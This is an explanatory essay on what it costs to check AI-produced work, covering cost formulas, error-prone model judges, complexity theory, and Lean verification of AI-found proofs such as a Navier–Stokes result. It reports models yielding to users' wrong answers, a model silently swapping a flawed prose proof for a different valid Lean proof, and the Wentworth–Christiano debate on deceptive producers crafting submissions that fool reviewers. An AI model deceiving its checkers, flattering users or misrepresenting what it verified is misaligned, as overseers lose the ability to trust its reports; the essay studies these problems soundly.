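# The cost of checking AI work in machine-checkable and open-ended domains

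## What makes an answer cheap or expensive to check?

Checking cost is the money or time it takes to decide whether a candidate answer is good. Producing cost is the money or time it takes to make one candidate answer, good or bad. AI systems have lowered producing cost for a great deal of intellectual work. A language model can draft a proof, a program or a market analysis in minutes, often for a few dollars or less. Somebody still has to decide whether the draft is worth keeping, and that checking cost depends heavily on the kind of work.

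A completed sudoku is correct if every row, column and box holds each digit once and the printed clues are unchanged. A program can confirm that in well under a second. A five-year company strategy is much harder to check. Experienced managers can argue about it for days and may still disagree. Its results take five years to appear, and even then nobody learns how the rejected strategies would have done.

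The sudoku is machine-checkable, meaning that a program can decide whether an answer is correct once somebody has written down the requirement, called the specification. The strategy is open-ended, meaning that no available program can decide how good it is, so people have to rely on experts or real-world results.

An answer can be quick to check when the checker doesn't have to retrace the steps that produced it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a short blog post, gives the standard example. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but a checker can confirm a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Other tasks offer no such shortcut. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often means doing the addition again. Checking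 can also take far more effort than producing. In one of Wei's examples, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but learning whether it is good for people would take years.

### The four parts of checking cost

The cost of checking consists of writing the specification or check, running it on each candidate, resolving disputed results, and the damage done by wrong verdicts. The specification or check is written first, and only once, however many candidates follow. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a set of test cases for a programming exercise, which are tedious to prepare but then make it possible to mark any number of submissions with almost no effort. Preparation doesn't always make marking this easy. If the question is "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous ones helps, but it may omit a correct answer.

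Running the check also costs money for every candidate answer. This cost is negligible for a sudoku but much higher when the checker is an AI model. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solve chains of modular arithmetic and give yes-or-no verdicts on answers. A verdict used 0.874 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) as a solution. Fact-checking costs even more relative to generation. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that having an AI agent fact-check a false news article cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating the article.

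Some checks also involve a feedback delay, the time between a piece of work and the real-world result that shows whether it was good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats this delay as the main driver of checking cost, which it models as an expert's wage times the delay, divided by the expert's experience. The delay runs from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Waiting counts as a cost in this model even when the expert puts in few hours, because until the result arrives an error can go undetected and somebody is liable for it. The formula divides by experience because a seasoned expert can often foresee the result, though such experts also charge more. These are modelling choices with no measurements behind them, and they probably overstate the cost where mistakes are easy to reverse.

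Disputed results also cost money, as when two reviewers disagree, or when a test fails and an engineer has to find out whether the program or the test is at fault. *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a programmer's blog post on whether generative AI pays for itself, describes a junior developer who accepts a wrong answer from a model and builds on it. When a senior colleague steps in to help fix the problem, the cost of checking rises twice as fast because two people are now working on it.

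The last factor is the damage from wrong verdicts. A false acceptance lets a bad answer into a product, a treatment plan or later research, while a false rejection discards a good answer. This damage is easy to leave out of cost estimates because it appears later and often falls on someone else's budget.

### The price of one good answer

Suppose a share p of candidates is good, each candidate costs g to produce and v to check, and the check never errs. If attempts are independent, it takes 1/p of them on average to get a good one, and each costs g + v. So:

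cost of one good answer = (g + v) / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning but omits the checking term, which Zhao and colleagues include. It divides the price of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected price of a correct solution, which makes sense for benchmark questions that come with an answer key.

If one candidate in ten is good (p = 0.1) and each costs $2 to generate (g = $2), one good answer costs $2.01 / 0.1, or $20.10, with a program that checks each candidate for a cent. With an expert who charges $500 to read each candidate, it costs $502 / 0.1, or $5,020. If g falls to $1, the machine-checked answer drops to $10.10, about half, but the expert-checked answer drops only to $5,010. Nearly all the money in the second case pays the expert to read candidates, on average nine failures for each success, so cheaper generation saves little.

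Better candidates help most when checking is expensive. Suppose a stronger model costs $20 per attempt, ten times as much, and is right half the time. With the one-cent check, it raises the cost per good answer from $20.10 to $40.02. With the $500 check, it lowers that cost from $5,020 to $1,040. It therefore makes sense to make many rough attempts and keep whichever one passes when checking is cheap, but to spend heavily on each attempt before anyone reads it when checking is expensive.

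The formula leaves out the cost of building the check. If building it costs F and it is used for K tasks, each good answer costs an extra F/K. A $5,000 check for a task that comes up once brings the machine-checked price to $5,020.10, which is ten cents more than the expert's price. Spread over a thousand similar tasks, the same check adds $5 to each. Much work that a program could in principle check goes to human reviewers only because nobody will need the check a second time.

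A person can also do the task without the AI system. *The Futzing Fraction* divides the total time per success by the time a person would need unaided, so any result above 1 is a loss. In its worked example, the task takes a person 45 minutes, while each attempt with the model takes 5 minutes to prompt, 1 to run and 5 to check. The fraction is 0.49 if half the attempts succeed, 0.98 if one in four does and 1.22 if one in five does. Checking time matters as much as the success rate here. If half the attempts succeed but each check takes 20 minutes, the fraction is 1.16. The post also argues that people misjudge both quantities because they remember a four-hour task finished in ten minutes better than the failed attempts. That seems plausible, but the post offers no data for it.

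### When the check makes mistakes

Real checks err in both directions. Let s be the share of good answers that the check accepts and f the share of bad answers that it accepts. Then:

share of accepted answers that are good = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1,000 candidates go through a fairly accurate check, which accepts 90% of good candidates (s = 0.9) and 5% of bad ones (f = 0.05). If 10% of the candidates are good (p = 0.1), the check accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones, so 67% of what it accepts is good. If 1% are good (p = 0.01), it accepts 9 of the 10 good ones and about 50 of the 990 bad ones, and the share falls to 15%. Since s and f are the same in both cases, the share falls only because fewer of the candidates are good.

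False acceptances matter most for hard problems, where good answers are rare. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) present a theoretical model of a system that generates candidates, keeps the ones that pass a check and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, good candidates become scarcer, and at a fixed false-acceptance rate the bad ones eventually outnumber them among new acceptances. They call this a contamination trap. To keep 67% of accepted answers good while the share of good candidates (p) falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the false-acceptance rate (f) has to fall from 5% to about 0.45%, so the check has to become about eleven times stricter. Retraining can also let the bad answers shape later candidates.

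Producing more candidates doesn't get around this, because it raises the chance that something passes but not the chance that what passed is good. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves that if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, its success rate rises towards the share in the formula above but never exceeds it, however many candidates it draws. He calls this limit the precision ceiling.

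In practice, f, the share of wrong answers that a check accepts, varies widely. Iyengar collected existing verdicts from eight model judges (AI models that grade answers) on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a batch that is 10% good before the check is only 17% good after it. Test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, accepted a smaller share of wrong answers, but the share depended on which model wrote the program. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost in step with ability, probably because strong models no longer make the blatant errors that simple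 tests catch. Since f depends on the model as well as the check, it should be measured again when the model changes.

One remedy is to check each answer more than once. Zhao and colleagues show that if the checks' errors are independent and an answer must pass every check, each extra check multiplies the ratio of bad to good answers among those that pass by f/s, which is 1/18 in the example. At p = 0.01, a second check raises the share of good answers from 15% to 77%, and a third raises it to 98%, but each extra check also discards a tenth of the remaining good answers.

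Judges often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority vote of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93% to 96%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. More verdicts settle a dispute only when the judges make different mistakes, and whether they do has to be measured on the task at hand.

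Wrong verdicts can cost far more than the check itself. Suppose each bad answer that slips through does $1,000 of damage. At p = 0.1, the example check lets through one bad answer for every two good ones, or $500 of damage per good answer. At p = 0.01, it lets through five and a half bad answers per good one, which raises the damage to $5,500, while the check still costs a cent to run. False rejections do the most harm when there is no second candidate to fall back on. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repaired software faults and a model judge that filtered its repairs. With only one attempt per fault, the filter cut the share of faults solved from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct repairs.

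### Checkability comes in degrees

*LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026), another blog post, sorts tasks into those where quality is a matter of taste, those where checking is easier than doing, and those where checking is nearly as hard as doing. Its examples of the last are translation, and finding one particular number in each of a million badly formatted PDF files. The categories are useful but not sharply divided, because the work of checking also depends on how accurate the results must be. Someone who only wants to know how often the model misreads the PDFs can check two hundred of them by hand, while someone who needs every number to be right has to open them all, which is thousands of times as much work.

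The work needed to check an answer can vary even within one puzzle. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), scripted users pressed wrong answers on eight language models. For the logic puzzles, a solver program computed the smallest number of clues that would refute the wrong answer. One clue was enough for some questions, while others about the same puzzles took 4, 8, 12 or 16. The models gave in 6.4% of the time on the one-clue questions and 29.7% of the time on the others. They mostly gave in on questions they could not solve anyway, and two of the models stopped giving in on these puzzles when run again with maximum reasoning. So the work a check takes depends on both the claim and the checker. The study also includes questions whose answers cannot be checked, such as the exact value of a quantity that nobody has measured.

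Most professional work mixes machine-checkable and open-ended questions. With a new piece of software, a program can check whether it runs, and a test suite can check whether it returns the right results on the cases somebody thought to write down. Whether the software should exist, and whether another team will be able to maintain it in three years, are open-ended questions, and a passing test suite provides very little evidence about either. *The Futzing Fraction* describes developers who launch a series of AI-written applications, checking the output as they go, and then find the code so hard to change that they must rewrite it.

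Wei's own example has the same problem. He writes that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but cannot tell from a quick look whether the site leaks passwords or would crash if a hundred million people logged in. Wei's five conditions for easy checking, which include speed and general agreement on what counts as good, hold for the visible features he has in mind.

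Catalini and colleagues therefore separate the tasks within a job into those that can be measured and those that can't. Once a piece of checking becomes measurable, as when a unit test replaces a reviewer's reading, they class it as work a machine can do and no longer as human judgement. People are left with whatever nobody has yet found a way to measure. Catalini and colleagues give business strategy as an example of a task that is costly to measure.

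A cheap check on one part of the work can still reduce the cost of checking the rest. In the earlier example, each candidate costs $2, one in ten is good, and an expert costs $500 per candidate read. If the imperfect one-cent check runs first and the expert reads only what it accepts, the expert reads 1.5 candidates for each good one instead of 10, and the cost of a good answer falls from $5,020 to about $772. The saving depends on how well the cheap check separates good from bad by the expert's standard, which a test suite may do badly if the expert is judging whether the software should exist. Even with a free and flawless first check, the expert would still have to read one candidate for each good answer, at $500.

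## Is checking easier than producing in theory?

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has a precise version of this question. It starts with problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition names three variables and can be met in any of three ways, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false meets every condition. With 100 variables there are 2^100 assignments, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about forty billion years to try them all. But given an assignment that works, a program can check it against every condition almost instantly.

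Computer scientists call that assignment a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains more than P, but nobody has proved it. The Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

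These definitions concern yes-or-no questions, but they also apply to finding solutions. A program that could answer 3-SAT questions could also find a satisfying assignment. It would set the first variable to true, determine whether all the remaining conditions can still hold, switch the variable to false if they can't, and then do the same for the next variable. With 100 variables, it would answer about 100 questions. So if P = NP, finding a solution would take polynomial time, just as checking one does.

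If P ≠ NP, no program solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time. The same is true of every other NP-complete problem, meaning any problem in NP for which a polynomial-time algorithm would give one for all of NP. But P ≠ NP would not imply that typical cases are hard, and engineers already solve some 3-SAT problems with millions of variables. It also would not establish how much harder finding a solution is than checking one. Nor is a polynomial-time check always quick in practice, since a check that takes n^100 steps counts as polynomial but needs 2^100 steps when n is 2.

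An algebraic version of the question may have been answered. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-verified proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof shows that no polynomial-size scheme of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined on a grid of numbers. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so P versus NP remains open.

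### Checking a matrix product

Checking can be cheaper than producing even for problems in P. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n × n matrices A and B takes n³ multiplications, which is a trillion for n = 10,000. Suppose somebody claims that a matrix C is the product. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test this without multiplying A by B:

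1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r to get a new list, Br.
3. Multiply A by that list to get A(Br).
4. Multiply C by r and compare the result with A(Br). If they differ anywhere, C is wrong.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications. Each trial does this three times, which takes 3n², or 300 million, multiplications. Twenty trials take 6 billion, about 1/170 of the trillion needed to compute the product.

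A single trial can miss an error. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the trial reveals the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the trial misses it. The list (1, 1) also reveals the error and (0, 0) doesn't, so two of the four possible lists reveal it.

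A trial misses a wrong product at most half the time. Suppose C has an error in row i and column j, and fix every coin toss except the one for position j. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in row i by exactly the size of the error, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two outcomes. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss a wrong product is at most 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million. With exact arithmetic, the check never rejects a correct product.

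This guarantee holds even if somebody designed the wrong matrix to pass, provided that the coin tosses come after C is fixed.

Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap. OpenAI claimed in November 2026 that the number of operations the best possible method needs grows as n^(9/4), ignoring constant factors. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that only part of the proof has been machine-checked. If the claim holds, checking, which takes a number of operations that grows as n², will always be faster than multiplying for large enough matrices, but its advantage will grow only as n^(1/4). At n = 10,000 that factor is 10, compared with 10,000 for the schoolbook method.

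### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 3-SAT, nobody has proved that checking a solution takes less work than finding one by any comparable margin. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c above zero, every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If c were 0.3, every ten extra variables would multiply this minimum by eight, while checking a proposed assignment would still take one pass through the conditions.

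On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved ETH. Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The model's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that, apart from a polynomial factor, is

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

The O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n takes the place of ETH's constant c and shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any positive c.

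The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, though. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction equals 1 at 65,536 variables, so the algorithm is no better than trying every assignment. It doesn't fall to one half until 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. The true constant may differ, but the formula is no reason to expect faster software.

The disproof matters mostly because other researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems need exponential time. Some of those conclusions would now be false. One concerns *Vertex Cover*, which asks for the fewest junctions at which to post guards so that every street has a guard at one or both ends. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), it and several related problems would have subexponential algorithms. Other conclusions would lose their proof but might still be true.

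The algorithm does not improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Any NP problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation may need many more variables. Suppose a problem of size n becomes a formula with about n log n variables. The exponent of the running time is then roughly n · √log n · log log n. This is larger than n, so the algorithm would be slower than existing methods that take about 2^n steps.

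The disproof would not refute P ≠ NP, which is a weaker claim than ETH. P ≠ NP only rules out polynomial-time algorithms, and the new algorithm is far from polynomial. For a million variables, n³ is about 2^60, while the new algorithm's running-time formula, with its constant set to 1, gives about 2^967,000.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026) propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no program solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm is far from that fast, since it shrinks the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. Under this hypothesis, finding a solution would still take vastly more steps than checking one, and most of the old arguments would work with slightly weaker conclusions.

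The evidence for the disproof of ETH is strong, though the review is unfinished. OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it the next day. Anthropic released its own proof soon after OpenAI's announcement. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow had not verified the proof, but he thought it safe to assume that ETH was false.

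Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine OpenAI's proof but wrote that their participation should not count as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the verdict as pending, and in early December Eurasia Review still called the results claims. Brunner and colleagues already treat ETH as false, which seems more likely to be right given the Lean check and the simpler proofs.

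### Claims about every case

A certificate in NP shows that something exists, such as an assignment that works or a route below a certain length. Showing that no such thing exists is often much harder.

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could check its length by adding up the distances. By June other researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long. It took them until May 2004 to prove that it was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine, Eurasia Review reports.

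The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every true "no" has a certificate that is quick to check. One example is "Is this formula true under every assignment?", where a single failing assignment proves the answer is no. A "yes" covers all 2^n assignments to the formula's n variables, so checking only some of them does not prove it. Many claims about quality have this form. One input that triggers a security flaw proves that a program has one, but the claim that a program has no security flaws concerns every input it could ever receive.

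Some claims about every case are easy to check because they have a short proof. For example, two lines of algebra show that the sum of any two even numbers is even. But most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ co-NP, which would mean that some true claims about every case have no short proof of any kind.

Other claims are probably even harder to check. A certificate that the first player can force a win in a complicated board game would have to give a good reply to every move the opponent might make at every turn. Written in full, this strategy can be far too long to read. A checker may not need to read it all if it can question the player who claims to have the strategy, as in interactive proofs and the AI debate schemes modelled on them.

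### The halting problem

For some questions, no general check exists, however long it may run. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

He starts by supposing that such a decider exists. Somebody could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses the decider to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If the decider's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it's no, D stops. If D halts when given its own text, the decider's answer must have been no, and if D runs forever, the answer must have been yes. The decider is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

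The trouble can arise with very short programs. A program of about ten lines could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would run forever if Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, is true, and halt if it is false. Running the program can settle the question only if it halts.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Examples of such properties are "never outputs a customer's password" and "always returns the correct tax".

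These theorems rule out a checker that is always right and always gives an answer, but not one that sometimes declines to answer. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) defines a verifier as a program that receives a program and a claim about it and answers "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if it says "true" only when the claim holds. One that always answers "don't know" is sound but useless. A useful sound verifier proves many claims and answers "don't know" to the rest, so it has no false acceptances but some false rejections.

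Cousot and colleagues also compare verifiers, which check a given claim about a program, with analysers, which find one. If the list of possible claims is finite, the two are equally powerful, because an analyser can try each claim on the verifier and keep the strongest that passes. If the list is infinite, no general procedure turns a verifier into an equally powerful analyser. In their setting, finding is therefore strictly harder than checking, even though neither can be done perfectly.

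### Wentworth and Christiano on halting programs

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), used the halting problem to argue that checking is not easier than producing in general. Producing a program that halts is easy, for instance one that prints a word and stops, but no method can check every possible program and always determine correctly whether it halts.

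Checking can also be harder than producing in the earlier example of two primes and their product. Choosing two primes and multiplying them is easy, but checking that a number has exactly two prime factors can be practically impossible if the producer supplies only the product. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate that is easy to check, but a producer who withholds the certificate can leave the checker with a hard problem.

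Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that somebody who orders work doesn't have to judge every possible submission. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one whose halting depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics, he can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Christiano compared this with ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile barely over six inches is hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Clear examples of halting programs are easy to write, so a customer who insists on clarity loses very little.

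Many websites already work this way. They don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether an arbitrary piece of it is harmless. Instead, they accept a small set of formatting commands and reject everything else.

Wentworth answered that the plan fails when the producer is trying to deceive. A deceptive producer will look for submissions that seem clear but are bad. For example, a program that starts at 1 and subtracts 0.1 until it reaches exactly 0 appears to stop after ten steps. But standard computer arithmetic stores 0.1 with a slight error, so the running total skips past 0 and the program never stops. A customer who accepts whatever looks obviously correct would accept this program.

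Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly accepts one in a thousand bad programs of some deceptive kind. If a programmer submits one by accident, the reviewer will almost certainly reject it. But an adversary who can predict the reviewer's verdicts can try a thousand variants in private and submit only a variant that would pass. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the thousand would pass is 63%.

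Christiano answered that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody points them out. A person may miss a security hole in a long program but recognise it when an assistant shows the input that triggers it, and AI systems could search for such flaws. He asked for a case in which even a correct claim of a flaw would be hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that people probably wouldn't notice such cases, so their apparent absence is weak evidence that they are rare. He also cited unreliable juries as a sign that people can hear a flaw explained and still fail to see it, though juries may go wrong for other reasons.

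Wentworth's halting example shows that checking isn't always easier than producing, and that the outcome depends on who chooses the example. It doesn't show that any particular piece of useful work is hard to check, because the customer can demand a clear case or a proof. Christiano's reply shows that the halting theorem is no obstacle when clear examples exist and the customer can reliably tell which ones are clear. His argument that flaws are easy to confirm applies only to flaws that somebody finds, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove there are none.

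It is still disputed whether the customer's sense of clarity is reliable against an adversary. Freivalds' check is reliable, because the coins are tossed after the answer is fixed. A sound verifier is too, because it never accepts a false claim, however the adversary words it. A human reader, or an AI model acting as judge, has no such guarantee, so Wentworth's rejoinder has force there. The same disagreement is part of the dispute over whether people could safely hand alignment research to AI systems.

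### From theorems to everyday tasks

P ≠ NP and the halting theorem describe the worst case over all inputs, and a particular job may be much easier. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, yet researchers found the shortest route through nearly 25,000 places in Sweden and proved that it was the shortest. Programmers routinely prove that individual programs halt, often by showing that a counter falls by one on each pass through a loop and that the loop ends when the counter reaches zero.

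Complexity theory also counts only a computer's steps, so it leaves out expert fees and feedback delays, which can make up most of the money and time a check takes.

All of these theorems also assume that someone has specified exactly what counts as a correct answer. 3-SAT has a specification, and so does "this program halts". For a program that sorts invoices by date, the specification could be that the output must contain the same invoices in date order, and a programmer could prove that the program does this for every possible list. But if the accountant also needed each day's invoices grouped by supplier, and nobody wrote that down, the program could pass the check and still fail to meet her needs.

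Open-ended work has no formal specification, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show whether judging a merger plan takes less work than drafting it.

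## What does it cost to check a mathematical proof?

Mathematicians can check the same theorem in two ways, which allows a direct comparison of costs. A referee, an expert who judges a paper for a journal, can read a proof in ordinary prose and decide whether each step follows from the ones before it. Alternatively, somebody can translate the theorem and its proof into a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant can check every step. This translation, called formalisation, used to take so much work that very few proofs were formalised. AI systems now formalise some very long proofs in hours. They mostly use Lean, the proof assistant that accepted the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

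### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. For example, this file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The first three lines state that if a is twice some number k, and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. The last three lines prove this by taking k and m, using k + m as n, and calling *omega*, a tool that comes with Lean, to do the remaining arithmetic.

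Lean expands those three lines into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step obeys the rules of logic and that the chain proves exactly the statement at the top. A reader has to trust only the kernel, because it rejects any faulty chain that results from a bug in *Omega* or a mistake by an AI system that wrote the proof. The kernel is short enough for experts to inspect, and programmers have written independent versions of it, so a sceptic can run the same proof through another version.

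There are two ways to cheat in Lean. One is to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean prints a warning but lets later theorems build on the gap, so a single "sorry" deep inside a large project can leave the final theorem unproved. The other is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but anyone who adds the axiom 0 = 1 can prove anything. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any hidden "sorry", so a reader can check for both in moments.

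The kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. If somebody leaves out the last "2 *" in the example, the theorem becomes only that a + b equals some number n, which is true of any two numbers. Lean would accept a proof of it. A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which takes a few seconds here and much longer for a theorem about quantum fields.

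Lean almost never accepts a bad proof of the formal statement, but it rejects many proofs that experts accept, because it requires every step and mathematicians leave out those their readers can supply. Filling in the missing steps made formalisation laborious.

### The cost before AI

In 2005 the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of a mathematics textbook took about a work-week. At that rate a 300-page book would take one person six years.

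The Kepler conjecture shows how much work both kinds of checking take on a hard problem. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 250 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the panel's chairman reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

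Hales found this unsatisfying, so he started a project to formalise the proof, which he expected to take about twenty person-years. He and more than twenty collaborators finished in 2014, eleven years after he began, having checked the proof with two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The formalisation settled the remaining doubt, but few other theorems could have justified that much work.

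### The Navier–Stokes proof

The cost had fallen sharply by August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems, and the model that found the arguments also formalised them all in Lean. Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at the company's public prices. The write-up ran to 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the software company noze. At Barendregt and Wiedijk's rate for textbooks, formalising that many pages would take one person nearly five years, and research papers are usually denser.

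A month later OpenAI announced a much larger proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal model found a flow that starts at rest, moves under a smooth force, and breaks down.

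The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, which are copies of the model that work on their own and exchange messages. It found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

So formalisation took about a fifth as long as finding the proof. The relative cost in money is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which implies $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI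 used an internal model, though, and its real cost may be quite different. OpenAI did not say what the 17 hours of formalisation cost. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, guessed $1 million or $2 million.

Cook, a mathematician and consultant, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise the proof, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. A reader guessed that the computing bill was about a tenth of what those hours would cost. Even if that guess is several times too low, the saving is large.

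The 17 hours also have to be spent only once. Once the Lean code exists, anyone can run the kernel on it again without trusting OpenAI or following the argument. A referee's judgement can't be reused this way, because the next sceptic has to read the paper from the beginning. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct, but left open whether it would survive further scrutiny.

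Readers still had to understand a proof after it had been formally checked. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen responded to one of the August results, which continues from where his own work on the problem had stopped. He presumed the proof was correct because it had been formalised in Lean, but he expected to need some time to digest it.

### Did Lean check the paper?

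OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean had not checked the paper. They distinguish between formalising a theorem and formalising a text.

To formalise a theorem, somebody must first translate its statement correctly into Lean. An AI system then searches for any proof that Lean accepts, using the prose proof as a guide. To formalise a text, the system must translate every definition, lemma (an intermediate result) and argument without changing its meaning. If Lean accepts the code, formalising the theorem establishes that the theorem is true, but only formalising the text can establish that the written argument is right.

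Their simplest example is the claim that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. Both steps fail at x = 0, where the factorisation gives −1 but p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the prose proof is still wrong, and a user who saw only that the code compiled could easily think the prose proof was correct.

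The model can also replace a good argument with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues gave it a correct proof of a fact about matrices, and it returned a valid Lean proof that skipped the original's main step and reached the conclusion in a different way.

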